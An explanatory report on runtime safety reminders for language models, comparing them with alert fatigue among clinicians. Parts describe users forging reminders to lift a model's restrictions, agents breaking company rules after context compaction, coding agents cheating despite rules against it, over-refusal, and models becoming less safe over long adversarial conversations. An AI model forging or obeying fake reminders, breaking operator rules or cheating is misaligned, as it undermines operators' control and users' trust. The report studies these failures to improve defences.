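# Designing runtime safety reminders for language models without causing alert fatigue or capability loss

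## What a runtime safety reminder is and why long conversations need one

A runtime safety reminder is a short safety instruction that a developer's software inserts into a conversation with a language model after the conversation has begun. It does not change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Developers use reminders because models tend to follow their instructions less closely as a conversation gets longer. However, poorly targeted reminders may cause the model to refuse harmless requests or perform worse on ordinary tasks. A similar problem in hospitals is alert fatigue, in which clinicians respond less to warnings when they are too numerous, too repetitive or irrelevant. It is less clear whether language models are prone to anything similar.

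### Where a reminder enters

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly the size of a short word. It generates each new token from the contents of its context window, the text it can take in at once. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested models whose windows hold between 400,000 and about a million tokens. The window begins with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which users normally do not see. The turns follow, each made up of a user's message and the model's reply.

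An agent is a model that software runs in a loop with tools such as a search engine or a mail program. *Slipstream* (2026) describes a loop in which the model reasons over the conversation so far and calls a tool, and the tool's output, or tool result, enters the context before the next step. An agent can fill hundreds of thousands of tokens this way after a single message from a person.

Suppose a travel company runs an assistant whose system prompt says to share booking details only with the person who made the booking. A customer spends twenty turns rearranging flights, then asks which hotel Dana Price is staying at, adding that they work together. The company's software detects a question about a third party and, before the model receives the message, appends a reminder saying "Share booking details only with the person who booked. If this isn't relevant to the request, carry on as normal."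 The model looks up the name, and the tool returns the hotel and room number. Because the rule now appears just before that result instead of twenty turns earlier, the model is more likely to offer to pass on a message without revealing the hotel. Next the customer asks whether it will rain in Lisbon. If the software attaches the same reminder, the model should disregard it and give the forecast.

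### Anthropic's six reminders

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the system prompts of its consumer apps, and they describe a working system of this kind. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six reminders: image_reminder, cyber_warning, system_warning, ethics_reminder, ip_reminder and long_conversation_reminder. Anthropic may send one "when a classifier fires or another condition is met". A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories. A reminder's trigger is the rule, schedule or classifier that determines when it is sent.

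Only the long_conversation_reminder comes with an explanation. Anthropic appends it to the user's message to help the model keep its instructions over a long conversation, and the model is to follow it when relevant and otherwise continue normally. Most of the other reminders' names suggest their subjects, but the passage doesn't give their wording or the thresholds that trigger them. Because users can forge a reminder by typing text inside tags and attributing it to Anthropic, the company tells the model to treat tagged text in user messages with caution. It also states that its own reminders never reduce the model's restrictions, so any reminder that does is fake.

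The list stayed the same through most of 2026. The same six names appear in the April prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, published in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, and again in September in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 are newer, and their lists may differ.

The published prompts are also incomplete. They cover the web and mobile apps but not the API, through which other companies build on Claude. The software developer Willison (2026) notes in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic does not publish the prompts of Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its agents for programming and office work. Willison also asked Fable 5.1 about ending abusive conversations and got a detailed set of rules that the published prompt does not contain. According to its answer, the rules came from extra blocks of text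 that depend on which features are switched on. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, but unpublished text is a plausible source for rules that specific.

### Why behaviour drifts

Drift occurs when a model's behaviour moves away from its instructions as a conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews research that found significant drift within as few as eight rounds of conversation. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training for this skill produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. Reminders are therefore not the only remedy. How well they work should depend on what causes the drift, and researchers have proposed more than one cause.

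The best-known candidate is attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs all the earlier tokens as it generates the next one. The weights add up to one, so each new token takes up a share that could otherwise go to the system prompt. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) proposed this as a hypothesis and tracked the system prompt's share over twelve conversations with LLaMA2-7B, a small and now old model. It plotted one of the model's many attention heads, where the share dropped sharply between turns and stayed roughly level within each turn.

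Xiang (2026) measured this more carefully in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, giving small open models pairs of different prompts, each pair followed by the same human-written text, and tracking how far apart the model's internal states remained. After $t$ tokens the gap had shrunk roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.55 and 0.7 in trained models beyond the first layers. At those rates, ten times as much text leaves between a fifth and a little over a quarter of the gap, even though the whole prompt is still in the context window. Artificially raising the attention on the prompt stopped the decay in a model at an early stage of training, which is good evidence that dilution is a cause of the forgetting.

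Xiang also found that attention weights alone are a misleading guide to influence, because some tokens attract a lot of attention but carry little information. This weakens the 2024 evidence. In another of Xiang's findings, mildly boosting attention to the instruction made models follow it more closely but also made them echo it in their replies.

A second explanation concerns the other text in the context window. *Rhea* (2025) distinguishes early errors that spread through later turns, user instructions buried under the model's own wordy output, and a gradual shift of focus from the overall instruction to the latest messages. Sycophancy, models' tendency to give people the answers they seem to want, may also contribute.

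Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, offer some support for this view. They tested three open-weight models on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons, with a second copy of each model playing a persistent user. A safety classifier judged every reply. The share judged safe fell from 85–100% at the first reply, depending on the model and the request, to 38–61% by the sixth and 15–44% by the fifty-first. Over the same period, the classifier generally rated the simulated user's messages as increasingly safe, even as the models' replies became less safe. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions in the context made further ones more likely. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because an innocent-looking follow-up can still pursue the original aim, and dilution would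 also produce a steady decline.

Many safety rules are prohibitions, which may be especially fragile. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a Mistral Large model's compliance with one "do not" rule fell from 73% at turn 5 to 20% at turn 25, and with another from 100% to 53%, while its compliance with all three "do" rules was 100% at the end. The pattern is uneven, since compliance with other prohibitions barely changed and Qwen 3.5 did poorly on one "do" rule throughout.

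### When a summary deletes the rule

Both explanations so far apply only if the rule is still in the context window, and in long agent sessions it may be gone. When the history grows too long, the software has a model summarize it, discards the original and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. Agent software often does it well before the window is full, because accuracy falls as the context grows.

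Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how this can affect safety. Each test session opened with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, continued with a long run of harmless work, and ended with a request that would break the rule. Chen graded the agent's final tool call, checking details such as the recipient's address, so the result did not depend on interpreting its reply. With the full history in view, none of the seven models broke a rule. After a single compaction, they did so in 30% of sessions, compared with 47% when Chen left the rule out from the start. Rates after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, though each model's figure comes from only 27 sessions.

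Agents violated the rule in none of the 90 sessions where the summary included it and in 38% of the 315 where it did not, a count that includes sessions with planted hostile text. A further check on GLM-5.1 came close to testing a reminder directly. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen removed it from a summary, and never when Chen put it back into the same summary. Chen then had the software re-insert the rules word for word after every compaction, which took about 47 tokens and brought violations to zero in all seven models. Restating a precise rule also did not make the models overcautious, at least in a test of permitted requests on three of them. Agents with the re-inserted rule completed 99% of the requests, compared with 90% for agents that had the rule only in its original place.

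The size of the effect depends on Chen's conditions. The summaries were deliberately short, and raising the limit from 15 words to 300 cut violations from 28% to 7%. Violations of arbitrary company rules rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for norms that training already instils, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Rules in a system message that the software preserves did not decay, but the same rules did when delivered as a user instruction, a memory entry or a tool result. A reminder appended to a user's message is in the part of the history that compaction rewrites, so the software may have to send it again after each summary.

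More realistic work confirms that summaries lose rules, but has not yet shown that this causes violations. Salle and colleagues ran current agents on a long programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out nearly two, although the summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist. They also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which the summaries lost 6% of the users' requirements about what to build, but about 36% of instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. Overall, 81% of constraints survived, far above the roughly 17% that Salle and colleagues cite from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), which mostly tested open-weight models on artificially shortened histories. In the programming task, the agents that cheated had started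 before the first summary, so missing rules cannot explain why they began. The evidence that losing a rule leads to a violation comes mainly from Chen's constructed sessions.

### Regular interruptions

If the trouble is that instructions become a shrinking part of the text, the obvious answer is to keep adding more. Rivasseau (2025), in *LLM Reinforcement in Context*, proposes interruptions: control sentences that the operator inserts at regular intervals, whatever the conversation is about. With a system prompt of $s_p$ tokens and an interruption of $s_i$ tokens every $t$ tokens, the share of instructions in a context of length $l$ is

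$$\frac{s}{l} = \frac{s_p}{l} + \frac{s_i}{t}.$$

The system prompt's share of the context shrinks toward zero as the conversation grows. A 2,000-token system prompt makes up 20% of a 10,000-token context but only 1% of a 200,000-token one. Adding a 100-token reminder every 2,000 tokens keeps the combined share of the system prompt and reminders from dropping below 5%, however long the conversation gets.

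The arithmetic is correct, but it concerns the amount of text, while Rivasseau's larger claim is about control over the model. Text that makes up 5% of a conversation may not have 5% of the influence, and the fortieth copy of a sentence may not have the same effect as the first. Rivasseau ran no experiments and treats users' complaints about Anthropic's long-conversation reminder as a sign that the reminder works. Rivasseau also acknowledges two drawbacks: interruptions contribute nothing to the task, and they may keep the model focused on the rules to the detriment of other work. A fixed schedule brings these drawbacks to every long conversation, including the great many in which nothing is wrong.

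### Missed risks, needless interventions and overrides

A reminder design can fail by missing a risk, either because the trigger doesn't fire or because the reminder doesn't change a harmful answer. The trigger is especially likely to miss a risk that emerges only over the course of a conversation, when no single message looks alarming. OpenAI set out to address this problem in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A design can also fail by intervening needlessly, as when the travel customer asks about rain in Lisbon and gets a paragraph on privacy, or a refusal. Declining or diluting a harmless request in this way is called over-refusal. A more sensitive trigger generally misses fewer risks but causes more needless interventions.

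In medicine, a clinician overrides a warning by going ahead despite it. Similarly, a model overrides a reminder when it answers as if the reminder were absent. A developer can check for this by running the same conversation several times with the reminder and several times without it, since replies vary, and comparing the answers. If the model gives out Dana Price's hotel either way, it has overridden a reminder that applied, and the design has failed. If it withholds the hotel either way, the reminder was redundant.

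The weather forecast is also an override, and it is the correct answer. Anthropic's prompt instructs the model to continue normally when a reminder is irrelevant, and a model that let every reminder affect its replies would be less useful and no safer. A high override rate can therefore mean either that the model ignores valid warnings or that the trigger fires at the wrong moments and the model correctly ignores it. The developer can tell which only by checking whether the reminder applied in each case.

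## How often clinicians override alerts, and why

Clinicians override most of the drug alerts they receive. Hospitals have counted these overrides for more than two decades, but the count alone is ambiguous, as it is for language models. When experts review the patients' records, they judge many of the overrides correct, though the share varies widely by type of alert. Researchers disagree about why clinicians stop responding. The two main explanations are too much information at once and too much repetition over time, and they call for different remedies.

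### How an alert reaches a doctor

In many hospitals, doctors enter prescriptions on a computer. Software compares each order with the patient's record, using a database of rules about allergies, drug interactions, doses, age and kidney function. If a rule matches, the software stops the order and shows a warning, called an interruptive alert. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the alert by continuing with the order unchanged.

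Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, describe allergy alerts at a large teaching hospital in Alabama. An alert appears when the patient's record lists an allergy to the prescribed drug, to another drug of the same class, or to one that might provoke a similar reaction. A doctor who prescribes codeine to a patient with a recorded morphine allergy therefore gets a warning. To override it, the doctor picks a reason from a list. In 2023 the most common choices were "Interaction noted, will take precautions" (43%) and "Chart Review: No action" (29%). Physicians at the hospital told Masud and colleagues that clinicians often anticipate a false alarm and choose a meaningless reason, such as the default, so these choices are poor evidence of what the doctor was thinking.

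Clinical reminders, a second kind of message, suggest something the clinician has not yet done, such as giving a vaccination or ordering a diabetes test. They often appear when the clinician opens the patient's record. Overriding a reminder means not acting on the suggestion. For both kinds, researchers mostly count clicks and orders, which can miss a warning's effect. For example, a doctor who keeps the prescription but watches the patient more closely because of the alert is still counted as overriding it.

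### Override rates

The often-repeated figure that clinicians override 49–96% of drug safety alerts comes from *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs, Aarts, Vulto and Berg. Of the 17 papers the review found, nine reported override rates, and seven of those nine were from teaching hospitals. The range covers results for particular kinds of alert in particular places, so it is a poor guide to the override rate at a typical hospital.

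Some override rates fall outside this range. Doctors in one hospital overrode only 27% of alerts about serious overdoses, an early hint that severity matters. A Canadian study reported override rates of 35% for interaction alerts and 43% for contraindication alerts, but van der Sijs and colleagues suspected that these figures were artificially low because the study had moved some of these alerts into a separate toxicity category, where the rate was 84%.

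Override rates in newer studies are no lower. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies with average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. At the Alabama hospital, clinicians overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 allergy alerts they received in 2023. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals and a 95% override rate. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, clinicians overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts.

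Override rates can be lower, however. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* followed a narrower alert between 2020 and 2024, which warned doctors when they prescribed certain painkillers to patients whose genes make them slow to break those drugs down. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The rate was 4% in emergency medicine and 57% in rheumatology for the same kind of genetic warning. Doctors overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before and about 4% of the rest (calculated by subtraction).

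### When an override is the right decision

An override is appropriate when the warning does not apply or the doctor has good reason to accept the risk. The allergy list may be out of date, the patient may have taken the drug safely for years, or there may be no better treatment. Van der Sijs and colleagues also point out that obeying an alert can be a mistake if the doctor withdraws a drug the patient needs. In two of the studies they reviewed, 36.5% and 39% of alerts were false alarms. In one of these studies, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of doctors' overrides of valid alerts.

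Harm after an override was also uncommon in these early studies. Three found adverse events after 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overrides. Preventable adverse events followed 0.8% of overrides in one study and none in another. But Masud and colleagues cite research linking inappropriate overrides to a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from a drug.

Poly and colleagues collected studies in which pharmacists, physicians or nurses judged each override against written criteria. The share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across the studies.

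| Type of alert | Alerts that clinicians overrode | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63.4–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56.3–95.6% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–96.8% | 43.9–88.8% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 2.1–87.1% | 14.3–57% |
| Kidney function | 74.4–97.1% | 27–87.5% |

The lowest figure for kidney alerts should probably be 12%, because the review's table includes a study with that result. Reviewers within a study usually agreed with one another, but each study used its own criteria, so differences in strictness may explain some of the spread. Even so, allergy overrides were mostly right in every study that judged them, while overrides of alerts for older patients were more often wrong.

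Two studies in the review show that the override rate can be misleading by itself. In an intensive care unit, doctors overrode 93% of dose alerts, and reviewers judged 88.8% of those overrides appropriate. In a study of kidney alerts for outpatients, doctors overrode 78.2%, but only 29.4% of the overrides were appropriate. Out of every 100 alerts, doctors wrongly dismissed about 10 in the first study and about 55 in the second, even though the first had the higher override rate.

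Clinicians can also make serious mistakes when their override rate is moderate. The doctors in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* accepted 40% of 24,849 interaction alerts, and their hospitals had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 68.2% appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as a sharp fall in blood pressure, heart damage, and serotonin syndrome, a toxic reaction to certain drug combinations. The share of mistakes among all the clinicians may have been different, because the sample came from the heaviest overriders.

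The Alabama data are harder to interpret. In 70% of the allergy alerts, the patient had already received the drug, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy went on record. Only 9.7% of alerts concerned the exact drug on the allergy list. Masud and colleagues conclude that the hospital may be able to suppress 52% to 70% of these alerts safely. Most of the overrides therefore look reasonable.

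However, clinicians overrode 98.9% of alerts for drugs the patient had already received and 98.8% for drugs with no record of earlier use. They overrode 98.5% of alerts for recorded reactions that could be life-threatening and 98.9% for milder ones. If doctors had weighed each warning, these gaps should have been much larger, as they were with the painkiller alerts. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, doctors did take the patient's history into account, and the odds of accepting an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had already had the drug. Masud and colleagues acknowledge that their clinicians may override by habit. If so, these clinicians were right most of the time without considering the warning, and they would also override the few alerts that mattered.

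### Two explanations of alert fatigue

Most people use "alert fatigue" to mean habitual dismissal of alerts, but few researchers measure it directly. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a way to tell whether fatigue was present, using the number of alerts as a proxy. Only three of the 22 reported whether overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after accounting for other causes. By that standard, a high override rate at one point in time is not evidence of fatigue, because clinicians may have found the alerts useless from the start.

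Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two mechanisms that other writers often conflate. The first is cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they have the time or attention to sort, and miss important warnings among unimportant ones. This predicts that clinicians will accept fewer alerts when more arrive together, when the patient's case is complicated, and when more of the alerts are uninformative. The remedy is to send fewer uninformative alerts or to reduce clinicians' other work.

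The second mechanism is desensitisation, in which a warning loses its effect through repeated exposure. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) quotes a definition of alert fatigue that describes only this mechanism. If desensitisation is the cause, a new alert should work best soon after its introduction and then steadily less well, even if the number of other alerts stays the same. A hospital could respond by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

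Clinicians could experience both overload and desensitisation at once; whether language models show either is a separate question. The distinction still matters in practice because redesigning an alert to look new will not help much if overload is the main problem, and even a well-chosen alert will eventually lose its effect if the main problem is desensitisation.

### Testing both in New York clinics

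Ancker and colleagues tested these predictions at a network of community health centres in and around New York City. They used records from January 2010 to June 2013 covering 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners). The clinicians received 1,266,325 clinical reminders and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

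The number of patients clinicians saw or appointments they held made no detectable difference to how often they accepted reminders. But each additional reminder per appointment was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate (95% confidence interval 18% to 40%). The analysis adjusted for other differences between clinicians, including how many illnesses their patients had.

Repetition was also associated with lower acceptance of reminders. Ancker and colleagues counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats. For each five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, the acceptance rate for reminders was 10% lower. The middle half of clinicians had repeat shares between 16.5% and 35.1%, and the estimate implies that acceptance falls by about a third across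 that range. The pattern for drug alerts was similar but uncertain, since clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate had little room to fall.

The 30% reductions compound. Take a clinician who averages one reminder per appointment and another who averages four. If the estimate holds at every step, the second accepts reminders at

$$0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.343$$

times the rate of the first, or about a third. If the first accepts 30% of reminders, the second accepts about 10%. Four reminders would still produce slightly more accepted suggestions in total, 0.41 per appointment against 0.30. But the total, which is proportional to $n \times 0.7^{\,n-1}$ for $n$ reminders, peaks at three. A fourth would lose more acceptances among the first three than it gained. The median clinician in the study received 3.2.

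This arithmetic assumes that the extra reminders caused the lower acceptance, which the study cannot establish. It compared different clinicians rather than varying how many reminders each clinician received. Those who received many may have had more complicated patients in ways that the count of illnesses did not capture. The extra reminders may also have been less relevant, in which case declining them was sensible. Ancker and colleagues could not check this because nobody reviewed whether individual overrides were appropriate.

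Low acceptance could even be a cause of frequent reminders rather than a result. A reminder about an overdue test may reappear until someone orders the test, so a clinician who accepts few reminders would receive more of them, with more repeats. The study gives some reason to take this seriously. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 87.9% of its later appearances for the same patient, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted the first.

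Clinicians who received more drug alerts per appointment were more likely to accept clinical reminders, by a factor of 1.91 for each additional drug alert, which goes against the overload explanation. Ancker and colleagues suspect that a hidden difference explains this result, perhaps that these clinicians' patients took many medicines. That is plausible, but a hidden difference large enough to nearly double acceptance could also distort the 30% figure.

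To test for desensitisation, the researchers tracked how 46 clinicians responded each month to six reminders that the clinics introduced during the study. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65. The fall was probably seasonal, since later in the winter more patients would already have had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the remaining three had no clear pattern.

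Six reminders is a small number, and these clinicians were already receiving more than 4,000 a year. They may have grown used to reminders in general before any of the six appeared, which would leave little further decline to observe. The result on repeats could also fit either explanation. Ancker and colleagues count it in favour of overload because a repeated alert seldom contains new information, but desensitisation also involves seeing the same message again. The study is good evidence that crowded and repetitive alerts are associated with low acceptance, but weaker evidence that familiarity plays no part.

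### Evidence of decline over time

The clearest evidence for desensitisation comes from alerts that asked physicians to refer patients to a clinical trial. *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012) followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks. Ancker and colleagues report that the physicians' response rate fell from about 50% to about 35%, and they put the decline at 2.7% a week. But a 2.7% weekly decline, compounded over 36 weeks, would have lowered the rate to about 19%. The original abstract gives 2.7% per "time period", and about 13 such periods would produce the observed fall.

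The response rate fell gradually, and physicians still responded to over a third of alerts after eight months. Desensitisation is one possible cause, but physicians may also have referred their most suitable patients early on, leaving fewer reasons to respond later. The alerts also asked for help with research, which is different from warning that a patient is in danger.

A more recent trial, reported in *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* (2026), used similar alerts to recruit patients with heart failure. Over six months, 216 clinicians received 1,191 alerts and enrolled 23 of 145 eligible patients. Patients who enrolled had typically triggered two alerts beforehand, while the median across all patients was 12 at first and 6 after the researchers changed the protocol. Alerts presumably stopped once a patient enrolled, so the comparison does not show that later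 alerts were useless, but they evidently achieved little for most patients. On days when clinicians saw a trial alert, they also received a median of 28 unrelated ones, so overload is as plausible an explanation as repetition.

Override rates have also risen over longer periods. Légat and colleagues cite two teaching hospitals where the rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, and another study in which it rose from 68.6% to 81.2% in five years. Desensitisation would produce such a rise, but so would an increase in the number of alerts or a drop in their quality over the same years. Few studies could settle which explanation is right. *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) found that 47% of the evaluations it covered took place within six months of a system's introduction.

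### Does the number of alerts matter?

Comparisons between hospitals have not shown the higher override rates at higher alert volumes that the overload explanation would suggest. Van der Sijs and colleagues found no relationship between how often a system alerted and how often doctors overrode it. In the studies they reviewed, doctors overrode 94% of the alerts from a system that flagged 14% of orders, but 55% of the alerts from one that flagged 30%. They cautioned that they had few studies to compare. Ancker and colleagues cite work by Bryant and colleagues that also found no correlation in 2014.

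These comparisons are a weak test, because hospitals differ in what their alerts are about as well as how many they send. A system with many relevant alerts can have a lower override rate than one with a few bad ones. The best evidence that volume itself matters comes from outside prescribing. In a randomised trial of public health messages, which Ancker and colleagues also describe, each additional message per week reduced clinicians' odds of remembering a message's content by 41%. Random assignment rules out most of the hidden differences that could bias the New York study, although remembering a message is not the same as acting on it. In another small study they cite, the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts was the number of less important alerts that arrived at the same time.

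Doctors' accounts fit this pattern. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites. The doctors complained about the number of alerts only when alerts were repetitive or irrelevant, or when several arrived together. Some found it efficient, and not tiring, to dismiss familiar alerts quickly, because they recognised them at a glance and still gave them a moment's thought. Ambiguous alerts wore them out because they took effort to interpret.

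The interviews also suggest that overload can lead to habit. Some doctors began by reading an alert carefully, found the effort too great, and ended up clicking through it automatically. Interviews with twenty volunteers cannot show how common this is, and people are poor at describing what they do without thinking. But these accounts give some reason to doubt that redesigning alerts would restore attention for long. One doctor said that changing an alert's colour or typeface would make no difference once it had appeared twenty times in a day, because "you just stop paying attention to it".

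## What has made medical alerts work better

Hospitals have tried to make alerts more effective by sending fewer of them and by changing how forcefully they interrupt. Several of these changes led clinicians to accept more alerts, but most of the gains were small, and acceptance is only a proxy for patients' health. The few trials that followed patients had mixed results. In one trial, more patients died with the alert than without it at two of the six hospitals.

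### Removing low-value alerts

The simplest remedy is to switch off a whole category of alerts. Johns Hopkins Bayview, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore, did this in January 2014. Its software rated drug interactions as mild, intermediate or severe, and the hospital stopped showing alerts for the intermediate ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after. The share of medication orders that set off an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the acceptance rate for alerts rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

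Although the acceptance rate rose, clinicians accepted fewer alerts in total. Among orders that produced a single alert, they accepted 398 of 19,217 interaction alerts before the change and 175 of 4,461 after it. The hospital avoided about 66 interruptions for each acceptance it lost. That may well be a good trade, but it depends on how many of the lost acceptances would have protected a patient, and the researchers did not measure harm.

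The acceptance rate could also have risen without clinicians paying more attention. If they had always accepted severe alerts more often than intermediate ones, removing the intermediate ones would raise the average. The researchers could not separate the two kinds in the earlier period. The alerts that the hospital left unchanged are a better test. Acceptance stayed at 7.7% for duplicate-drug warnings and fell from 21.4% to 17.9% for allergy alerts.

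Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston offers a cleaner comparison, because its records show the severity of each alert before and after a similar change. In March 2016 the hospital hid its least severe interaction alerts unless a clinician asked to see them. Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018) report in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* that this halved the number of interaction alerts. Acceptance of the most severe alerts rose from 9.1% to 12.7%, and of moderate ones from 6.9% to 9.2%. Showing fewer alerts probably helped, but clinicians still overrode almost nine in ten of the most severe alerts.

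The gain may have been small partly because clinicians still received many other warnings, such as those about doses and allergies. Medication alerts of all kinds fell only from about 35 to 28 per 100 orders. Wright and colleagues also suggest that clinicians who have stopped trusting a system may not regain that trust when it shows fewer alerts. If so, launching with few alerts would be better than launching with many and removing some later, but the researchers did not test this.

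### Suppressing repeats for the same patient

The New York study found that clinicians who dismiss a reminder once usually dismiss it again for the same patient. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* adds that alerts often prevent new prescriptions but seldom lead doctors to stop a drug the patient already takes. A warning that reappears at every renewal is therefore unlikely to change what the doctor prescribes.

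Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, describe one way to limit repeats. Their alert warned of a sudden loss of kidney function and appeared whenever a clinician opened the patient's record. Once the clinician had agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, the software silenced the alert for that clinician and patient for 48 hours, then showed it again if the patient still met the criteria. Other clinicians treating the patient still received it in the meantime. Everyone who saw the alert had the same 48-hour rule, so the trial cannot show whether the rule helped.

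Some duplicate warnings are easy to identify as useless. At Bayview, the software warned of a duplicate whenever the patient had received the same drug in the past 24 hours, even if doctors routinely reorder that drug several times a day. After the hospital removed the intermediate interaction alerts, duplicate warnings made up 77% of the single alerts, and clinicians overrode 92% of them. An exception for routine reorders would presumably have prevented many of these warnings.

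Suppressing an alert for a long time is risky, because a warning that was irrelevant on Monday may matter on Wednesday if the patient's kidneys have got worse. It seems sensible to lift the suppression when the dose or a relevant test result changes, though this is a judgement. Suppression seems to be the least tested of the remedies.

### Making triggers more specific

Switching off a category of alerts removes the useful ones along with the useless ones. A more specific trigger keeps the category but depends on more details about the patient or the setting. This is meant to raise the positive predictive value, the share of triggered alerts that flag a real risk.

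Even a correct warning can be unnecessary. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, reviewers judged that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the rest, either the interaction didn't matter for that patient or the doctor was already managing it. A trigger based only on the two drugs can't detect that the doctor is already managing the interaction, but one that also checks whether the doctor has ordered the recommended blood test sometimes can.

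The best evidence for specific triggers comes from a randomised trial of 9,887 patients in nine Dutch intensive care units. The researchers limited drug interaction alerts to combinations that are high-risk in intensive care, and the units adopted the new system in random order. Patients received 26.2 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations with the new alerts and 35.6 without them. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

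This is stronger evidence than an acceptance rate, because it counts the drugs patients received. But only five of the nine units had interaction alerts beforehand. In the other four, the trial introduced alerts and targeted them at the same time, so the 12% doesn't isolate the effect of targeting.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, supports the same conclusion. Alerts that combined a drug with a laboratory result improved prescribing in nine of the 11 studies that assessed them separately, while interaction alerts did so in five of 10. Both groups of studies are small and highly varied, and counting successes ignores the size of each effect.

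Narrowing a trigger can also fail. The Bayview researchers cite a study of drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Limiting the alerts to the drugs best known for this would not have improved the positive predictive value, and would have missed more than half of the patients at risk of a dangerous rhythm. The risk depended on other facts about the patient.

### Tiering by severity

Tiering means making warnings more forceful when the risk is more serious. The best-known evidence is *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009), which compared two academic medical centres that used the same interaction-checking service. Only one displayed alerts differently according to severity. The researchers analysed 71,350 alerts from February 2004 to February 2005.

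| Interaction alerts | Accepted at the tiered hospital | Accepted at the untiered hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| Overall | 29% | 10% |

The tiered hospital reached 100% on the most severe interactions because it used hard stops, which means the software would not let the doctor order both drugs, so that figure does not measure persuasion. The moderate alerts are more informative because doctors could override them at both hospitals. These alerts also account for almost all of the overall difference. Few of the tiered hospital's alerts can have been hard stops, since its overall rate was only 29%.

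A comparison of two hospitals can show that the one with tiered alerts had higher acceptance, but not that tiering was the reason. The hospitals may also have differed in their doctors, patients, screen layouts or training. Both used the same checking service, which rules out some differences in the content of the alerts. The large number of alerts does not rule out the other differences, because there was only one hospital of each kind. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide presenting the same results, suggests that the tiered hospital's doctors were less fatigued because fewer alerts interrupted them. If that is right, part of the benefit came from fewer interruptions.

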